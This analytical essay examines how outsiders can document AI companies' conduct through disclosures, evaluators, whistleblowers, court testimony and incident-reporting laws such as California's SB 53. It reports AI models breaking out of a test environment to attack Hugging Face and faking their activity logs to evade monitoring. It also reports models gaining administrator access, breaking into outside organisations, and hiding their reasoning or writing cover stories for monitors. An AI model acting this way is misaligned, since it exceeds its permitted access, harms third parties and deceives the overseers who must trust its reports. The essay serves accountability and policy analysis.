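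OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine the Hugging Face incident, and they published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. OpenAI had announced in July that the nonprofits would also publish the terms of their engagement. They investigated the models' behaviour, which need not include assessing the company's conduct, such as whether the staff on call gave good advice on 27 June.

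Anthropic's agreement with METR over its own break-ins looks broader. METR got eight weeks, with a possible extension, and access to records from outside the period of the incidents. It also got interviews with employees, who had permission to share confidential information.

Both companies have since made such access more permanent. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,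 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's terms for METR seem stronger than OpenAI's, which include a right to redact confidential information. Almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so OpenAI could redact a great deal if it used that right fully. A request for delay is weaker than a right to impose one, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree. The comparison with bank examiners also makes the arrangement look better than it is, because Anthropic can presumably send its evaluators away, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

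Readers can judge a redacted report better if the evaluator marks each cut and says what kind of information was removed. The evaluator should also disclose any delay, since a finding that a model is dangerous is much less useful after the company has released the model.

### What a company can leave out

Voluntary disclosure reveals facts that no other source would have supplied. The organisations that Claude broke into had not detected the break-ins, and Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked but could not have known about the warnings inside OpenAI in May and June. Companies also sometimes report near misses. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its models had exploited various faults in its test environments, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere.

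Companies occasionally disclose their own lapses when no model has misbehaved. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a safety report in which Anthropic corrected an earlier one. The company also disclosed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was among its most capable, and for about two weeks the contractors could use it without filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. The case is unusually useful for a catalogue of company conduct because the failures were those of the company and its contractors.

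AI companies choose which of their own records to search. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, and its first search missed a case that had been in them since January. A company that never looks has nothing to disclose and may appear safer than one that checks hundreds of millions of records, so an entry should show how many records the company searched and over what period.

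A company that discloses an incident chooses whether to name the organisations affected. OpenAI calls one affected business "Organization 1", and Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names nobody can ask the organisations for their side. In the Philadelphia case, reporters learned exactly when Anthropic had told the police because the police published their own statement.

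A company's statement can be accurate and still leave out something important. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later it disclosed a separate incident on 19 July, in which an internal model from the same family as Astra, its next release, had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI noted that this model was distinct from Astra and trained differently, and the July statement remains true. But someone who read only that statement would have had no reason to worry about Astra. Similarly, OpenAI's blog post about the Hugging Face incident does not mention Australia, although OpenAI staff had documented the Medicare breach there two weeks before the post was published.

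Companies' incident disclosures almost never identify the people who made the decisions. Anthropic wrote that it was following "a blameless postmortem culture", much like aviation's approach to near misses. A company writing in that spirit rarely explains who approved a test or who decided to wait before telling a victim. A catalogue of company conduct needs to record how senior the decision was and which internal rule applied, but it doesn't need the names of junior staff.

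Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has asked Anthropic for some of this information. He wrote to the company on 10 August and received an answer two weeks later. His office then sent a follow-up letter asking for the internal rules on when staff must report an incident to Anthropic's leadership, the people affected and the government. With those rules, an outsider could compare the 81 days it took to inform the Philadelphia police with a standard Anthropic had set for itself.

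## What do insiders, journalists and courts bring to light?

Casar could ask for Anthropic's reporting rules because companies usually write such rules down. But some evidence of misconduct exists only in private messages or people's memories. A company doesn't have to disclose in a system card that testers asked for more time. When an executive overrules safety staff, the argument takes place in a meeting or a chat channel. A retaliatory dismissal can look like any other on paper, and directors may not know that an executive has misled them.

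Ferrant's own documents might show that it released its model before finishing the tests. They would not show that the head of testing had asked for two more weeks, or that the head of product had refused and then told the board that the testers were satisfied. Outsiders could learn these facts only from someone who was there, or from a court or investigator with the power to demand the messages.

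### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI once asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI that they had already earned. William Saunders, who resigned in February 2024, told a Senate hearing that people who signed also could not tell anybody they had done so, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. This secrecy distorted the public record, because outsiders who heard little criticism from former staff could not tell whether those people were content or had promised to keep quiet.

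Vox reported the terms in May 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that the clause allowing it should never have been in the company's documents. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

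The evidence in this case is unusually good for a story that began with insiders. The terms were in writing, so nobody had to rely on memory, and Altman's admission lets a compiler judge OpenAI by a standard the company itself accepts. An entry should include his statement that OpenAI never used the clause, although a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for "a right to warn" about advanced AI. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Whistleblower laws gave them little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

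Employees who are free to speak can still lose their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An entry can give the sequence of events, the company's reason and her denial, but it cannot describe the dismissal as retaliation. Establishing retaliation would require evidence of who decided to fire her, when the discrimination complaint arose and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints. Outsiders seldom see such evidence unless the employee sues.

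### What two dozen unnamed sources can establish

Many insiders talk to reporters on condition of anonymity. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates". They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

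An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes the account of what employees believe.

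The article has many sources and drew no denial, so it is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies. It is weaker evidence of how common those doubts are, because two dozen people are a small fraction of the companies' workforces, worried employees are more likely to contact a reporter, and some of the sources work at neither company.

The claims about the models themselves are even harder to assess. Readers cannot tell which sources ran the tests and which heard about them from a colleague, so the accounts may not be independent. The headline's description of the models as "too powerful to ever release" also goes further than the reporting, since some of the insiders think the problem is fixable. However, some public evidence is consistent with the sources' claims. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast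 for us to keep safe", and unreleased OpenAI models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

This article doesn't yet support an entry in a conduct catalogue, because it identifies no particular decision. Safety frameworks are supposed to lead companies to hold back models that employees consider unsafe. The employees who told Mills that executives would choose profits over safety were expressing a fear that might turn out to be wrong. But a compiler can use the article to ask each company which model failed which test, and whether its staff still use that model. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for some large internal deployments, so the answer could lead to an entry.

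Readers can judge a named source much more easily than an unnamed one. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he wrote that safety had come to "take a back seat to shiny products", as Nolan recounts. Leike had helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, so he was well placed to know, but he was also joining a competitor. A public resignation may also have political effects. LaCasse reported in September, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, that an Anthropic researcher's resignation had been the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill in the Senate. That claim came from unnamed people who had spoken to the news site Semafor.

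### Whom the law protects

Employees in California have more legal protection if they report misconduct to an official instead of a journalist. SB 53 gives the most protection to "covered employees", defined in the text published by FindLaw as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths that follow a loss of control over a model. It is not yet clear how many employees the definition covers. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could read it to cover everyone who works on information security, or to cover only part of a company's safety team. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

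| | Covered employees | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| What they may report | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | A violation of any law, including SB 53 |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or an employee with power to investigate |
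| Anonymous channel inside large frontier developers | Guaranteed | Uncertain |

In both cases the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information. But "catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

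If Ferrant were a large frontier developer, any of its employees could safely tell the attorney general that it had released the model before finishing the tests its framework required, because SB 53 legally requires such developers to follow their frameworks. If the framework didn't require those tests, SB 53 would not protect a tester who reported believing that the model might kill a dozen patients, because the expected harm would be too small. A contractor doing the same tests would probably have no protection under either law, even if Ferrant had violated its framework, although LawAI thinks some long-term contractors could argue that they count as employees.

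SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a covered employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees. According to FindLaw's text, the law forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. A company could not use an agreement like OpenAI's to stop these employees from going to the attorney general, but it could probably still use one to discourage them from criticising it in the press.

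Under the same law, large frontier developers must give anonymous whistleblowers monthly updates on their reports. They must also share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. LawAI warns that companies could often work out who made a report, and that the law does not explicitly stop them from trying. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, though an employee who sues can also win damages.

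None of these rules explicitly protects someone who talks to a journalist, so Mills's sources depend on staying anonymous. The attorney general need not publish what a whistleblower reports, so a protected disclosure may lead to an investigation without ever becoming part of a public record.

Winshell's investigation for the San Francisco Public Press found that legislators had narrowed the protections shortly before they passed SB 53. Early drafts covered contractors and board members as well as employees. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed contractors and board members, although an expert panel convened by the governor had recommended covering contractors. The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the bill, said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. When Winshell asked for the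 reasons, Wiener could not recall the details.

The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers in the technology industry, called the narrower scope "concerning". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying that companies feared for their trade secrets and that protecting too many people would have made abuse of the law more likely. Those concerns are a reason to control what people may disclose and to whom, but a less convincing reason to exclude contractors who want to report confidentially to the attorney general, particularly since companies often hire contractors to test models for safety.

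SB 53 protects covered employees who report a foreseeable catastrophic risk, and employees can also report that a developer has broken its safety framework, even if no harm has followed. Winshell therefore overstates one part of the case against the law when he writes that employees are protected only after someone has been hurt, unless they predict a catastrophe. A table in his article also lists SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. The law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm, helps define which employees are covered but doesn't limit what they may report.

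New York's general whistleblower law is broader in that it protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. According to LawAI, a danger to a single person can qualify.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 by Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, would apply a similar standard nationwide. It would protect AI employees who report violations of law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Existing federal law applies this danger standard mainly to government employees. Under the bill, AI employees could report inside or outside the company if they reasonably believed what they said, and the company could not use a contract signed in advance to force them into private arbitration.

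In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. If Congress does not pass the proposal before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

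Until then, much depends on companies' own rules. SB 53 requires a developer to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Outsiders can compare a published policy with the company's behaviour if it later punishes an employee who followed the procedure.

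### Evidence under oath

A lawsuit can bring out documents that no employee would dare to leak. Before the trial, each side can demand relevant records from the other and question witnesses under oath in depositions. The other side's lawyers can challenge a witness's testimony, and witnesses who lie risk prosecution for perjury. Much of the evidence used at trial then becomes public.

Court records also contain many unproven claims. A pleading, such as the complaint that starts a case, sets out what one side hopes to prove. Testimony is a witness's sworn account, and a finding is what the judge or jury decides is true. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is still at the pleading stage, so the claim that the company broke its internal policies remains an allegation.

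Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced a good deal of sworn testimony about safety but no findings about it. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders had abandoned its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. OpenAI argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, an advisory jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits of the claims.

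The most specific testimony came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had exempted a new model from review by the deployment safety board, an internal panel that examines models before release. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Tokenfeed, a news-summary site, adds that Murati contacted the company's general counsel and made sure the board reviewed the model anyway.

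Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. If Molo and Murati meant the same model and Tokenfeed's summary is right, her testimony supports his claim about the false statement but contradicts his claim that OpenAI skipped the review.

Molo also put his version to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He had no knowledge of the facts himself and assumed that Molo would prove them, so his testimony is not evidence that OpenAI skipped a review.

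Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described a different lapse. Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. An entry would need to state that Microsoft deployed the model and establish whether OpenAI had agreed. If OpenAI did not know, the failure looks more like poor control over a partner than a decision to avoid its own review.

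Two former directors gave evidence about what OpenAI's board knew. Natasha McCauley testified that directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", which is serious but too general to support an entry by itself. Shivon Zilis was more specific, describing an omission tied to a known release. She said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so whoever writes an entry should disclose the connection and look for board records that support her account.

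Murati's position was more complicated. She now runs a competing AI company, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the board to justify removing him. A fair entry based on her testimony might read:

In a deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board. The court made no finding on this testimony and dismissed the lawsuit because it was filed too late.

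The entry would also need Altman's answer to this particular claim, since his general denial of Musk's case is not enough. Careful wording also helps legally, because American and English law strongly protect fair and accurate reports of court proceedings from defamation claims.

An accurate record needs the transcript, because press accounts of the same testimony can differ. Khaleej Times reported that Murati had accused Altman of "creating chaos" among executives, while Bloomberg Government attributed the chaos to Musk. The rest of her testimony, as Khaleej Times quotes it, makes it much more likely that she meant Altman, but a compiler who had seen only the Bloomberg Government article would have named Musk.

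Even a complete trial transcript covers only the company that was sued. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. The trial gave the public sworn accounts of how OpenAI reviewed its models, but xAI's reviews were not at issue.

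## What must companies report by law, and who gets to see it?

Reporting laws are meant to cover every company above a certain size and to inform officials within days, whereas a lawsuit produces evidence about one company, usually long after the events. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish some documents, mostly about their policies and releases, and to send others to the state in confidence, mostly about accidents and internal risks. Anyone compiling a conduct catalogue can therefore read a company's framework but will probably never see any of its incident reports.

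### Whom SB 53 covers

Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The $500 million revenue test for a "large" developer includes its affiliates' revenue.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has crossed the computing threshold, because companies seldom publish the figure. In late January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, cites a May 2026 count of three models above the threshold, all from the same two companies. These counts are probably too low, since Anthropic has published a framework specifically to comply with SB 53. By 1 January 2027, California's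 Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can check which companies the definitions cover.

The threshold also leaves out smaller models that may be dangerous. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. SB 53 encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, and a company that trains only small models has no duties under the law.

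### What companies have to publish

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains its approach to ten subjects, including setting thresholds, using outside evaluators, protecting unreleased models from theft, responding to critical safety incidents and managing the risks of using its own models internally. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A company could therefore write a weak framework and fully comply with it.

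But once a company makes a specific promise in its framework, a decision that breaks the promise can be illegal even if it hurts nobody. If Ferrant were a large frontier developer, the state could act on its 12 May release without proving that a patient received the wrong dose on 3 June.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers must report little more than the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those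 concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A compiler should record these descriptions, because they show what an investigator could later ask for.

A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it uses only internally. It must publish one when it makes the model available to third parties, unless it is sharing the model mainly for development or testing. OpenAI therefore did not have to publish a report on the unreleased models that broke into Hugging Face.

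SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements is also narrow. It covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk and, for large developers, whether they follow their frameworks. In its first account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated". To apply the ban to that phrase, the state would have to show that it was materially misleading and concerned one of those subjects. OpenAI could still rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

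SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a release that skipped four promised tests might be one violation or four. For the smallest developer that qualifies as large, the maximum for a single violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under that section if it doesn't.

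The law includes no routine check on whether companies comply. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to satisfy opponents. Without audits, a carefully sourced entry in a public record may be one of the few things that can prompt an investigation.

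### What companies tell the state in confidence

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- **Interference with weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** People lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
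- **Deception.** A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already meet the legal definition of an incident. A company that expects an injury that hasn't happened yet may therefore not have to report it, unless its model has also deceived the company.

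In Ferrant's case, the company might have to report the overdose, because a patient was injured after the model switched off an alarm by itself. That would depend on whether this counted as a loss of control, a term SB 53 does not define. The company would not have to report the near miss, in which the pharmacist threw the bag away, or its decision to release the model early.

A company need only give the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The company doesn't have to explain who approved a test or when staff first noticed a problem. It may amend the report if it learns more, but the lack of any duty to do so is a serious weakness, given how much OpenAI and Anthropic had to add to their first accounts of their models' break-ins.

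LaRoche (2026) notes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents, but not to carry out any particular investigation or keep particular evidence. SB 53's five-year rule protects text that a company removes from published documents, but not the logs of an accident.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to disclose these assessments publicly. Under the final text, only officials with a specific need to know may see reports about internal use.

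Developers and members of the public can both report incidents to Cal OES in confidence through its reporting portal, according to the portal's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A watchdog could use it, or perhaps a company whose systems a model had attacked. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's.

Both kinds of document are exempt from California's public records law, which normally lets people request government files. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first give serious weight to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce an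 anonymised annual summary that combines information from the incidents it has reviewed. Readers may learn how many incidents there were, but not which developer was responsible for each.

Secrecy also makes it difficult to show that a company broke the reporting rule. An outsider who knows about an accident cannot request the file to check whether or when the company reported it. Even legislators seem to have trouble telling whether companies comply. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

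### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

At that hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53's text clearly supports him on the reporting criteria for model weights, catastrophe and loss of control, but it is less clear on the criterion for deception.

The clause on interference with weights covers only incidents that cause an injury. OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to a test, and there is no public evidence that their attack hurt anyone. Unless it did, the attack would not qualify even if the models had taken a frontier model's weights.

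The models' conduct fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm fell short of the definition's minimum, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would be strange to say that such a risk had "materialised" before anything close to a catastrophe had happened, though a critic might argue that a smaller harm should count if it grew out of a risk that could have become catastrophic.

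Models that got onto the internet from a test environment and attacked another company were arguably out of control, but the loss-of-control clause also requires death or bodily injury. This requirement was deliberate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes made to address opposition, including one that limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm.

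The deception clause requires no injury, so it is the only real basis for arguing that OpenAI had to report the attack. Mission Local reported that METR's investigation found the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. If they did so to avoid detection, that looks like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring.

The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because it covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. Mission Local describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation, which makes the exception sound broader than it is.

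It is harder to say whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that stealing test answers is nothing like killing 50 people. A critic could reply that the clause concerns what the behaviour reveals, and that about 700 agents able to attack a company together could do far more damage if they attacked a hospital or a power grid. SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. In practice, the company is the first to judge whether the clause applies, because nobody else may know that anything has happened.

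Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports, so the office may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it doesn't address the deception clause.

On this evidence, an entry should state that California considered the attack not reportable, and should not accuse OpenAI of failing to file a report. The deception argument is reasonable but untested. OpenAI could still have violated SB 53 if it departed from its own framework before or during the tests, because the duty to follow that framework does not depend on a critical safety incident.

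Requiring OpenAI to report the attack within 15 days would not have informed the public any sooner. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, and the report would not have been due until 4 August. A report on the earlier warning might have mattered more. Staff found the models' improvised message board on 27 June, but even if the law had covered that discovery, the report would not have been due until 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

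Because the state required no report, the public had to rely on what OpenAI and its invited investigators chose or agreed to publish. METR and Redwood Research agreed to examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local. They also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company responded, which are the questions that matter most to a record of its conduct.

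Besides the attack on Hugging Face, SB 53 did not cover several other incidents, including break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models and a case in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. The law's definition of an incident excludes most of the serious events that frontier developers disclosed in 2026.

### Attempts to strengthen SB 53

A month after the attack became public, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had earlier opposed the law. The request shows that OpenAI now considers the law too weak, but it is not an admission that the company should have filed a report. A large company may also find extra duties easier to bear than its smaller competitors do.

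Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, and CSIS reports that it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. Wiener had an interest in defending his bill and was running for Congress. Still, annual audits would have given the state information without relying on a company to decide that its own accident was serious enough to report. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

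Newsom has since moved closer to Wiener's position. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft safety rules, including a version of the "kill switch" he had rejected two years earlier. His office published recommendations on 18 November. According to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), they would give the state emergency power to shut down dangerous models, set baseline safety standards, require independent oversight and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, promised to move quickly on legislation, according to *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (Newsroom America, 2026), which is based on material from Newsom's office.

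None of these four measures would by itself make incident reports public or lower the threshold for filing one. Independent oversight could add more to the public record, but only if the overseers are allowed to publish what they find. The recommendations also won't be binding without legislation. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI cites other laws on its title page, so it may never lead to a ruling on what counts as a critical safety incident.

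### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. John Bailey compares them with California's in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues similarly see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. They add that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so both have an interest in the outcome.

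The Hugging Face case supports their point about information. SB 53 is supposed to supply evidence about AI risks, yet it did not require a report on one of the most widely discussed AI incidents of the year. Transparency may be a good place to start, but under SB 53's definition of an incident, the state depends on voluntary disclosure for much of the evidence it needs.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's law. According to CSIS, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. If a 72-hour rule had covered the message board that OpenAI's staff found on 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report it by 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the deadline applies only to events that qualify under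 the law, and New York sets the same high threshold for a catastrophe as California.

Illinois's law, SB 315, has the same deadlines as SB 53. It mainly differs in requiring developers to use outside evaluators, which California and New York leave optional. Evaluators could find unfinished tests or missing safeguards before an accident, so this requirement may reveal more about company decisions than faster incident reports would. Its value to a conduct catalogue will depend on what the evaluators can tell the public.

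*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials notice similar accidents at different companies, but the public still wouldn't see the reports.

The three laws may affect developers well beyond their own states. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply with the strictest common standard wherever they are based. Companies are more likely to do this for frameworks and outside evaluation than for incident reports, because a company can use the same framework everywhere but has no obvious reason to send New York's regulators a report that New York doesn't require.

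### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice details how its signatories commit to meeting the Act's requirements. The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

Under the Code, the deadline for a first report depends on what happened, as CSIS sets out:

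| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

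A breach like the one at Hugging Face would be much more likely to qualify under the Code than under SB 53, because the Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is injured. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to send its first report. It might have argued that the European rules did not apply to a model it had not released. If they did apply, the Code would also have required a series of follow-up reports, which California's law does not. OpenAI published its full account 37 days after it discovered its role. Regulators who receive compulsory updates are less likely to be left with only an incomplete first report.

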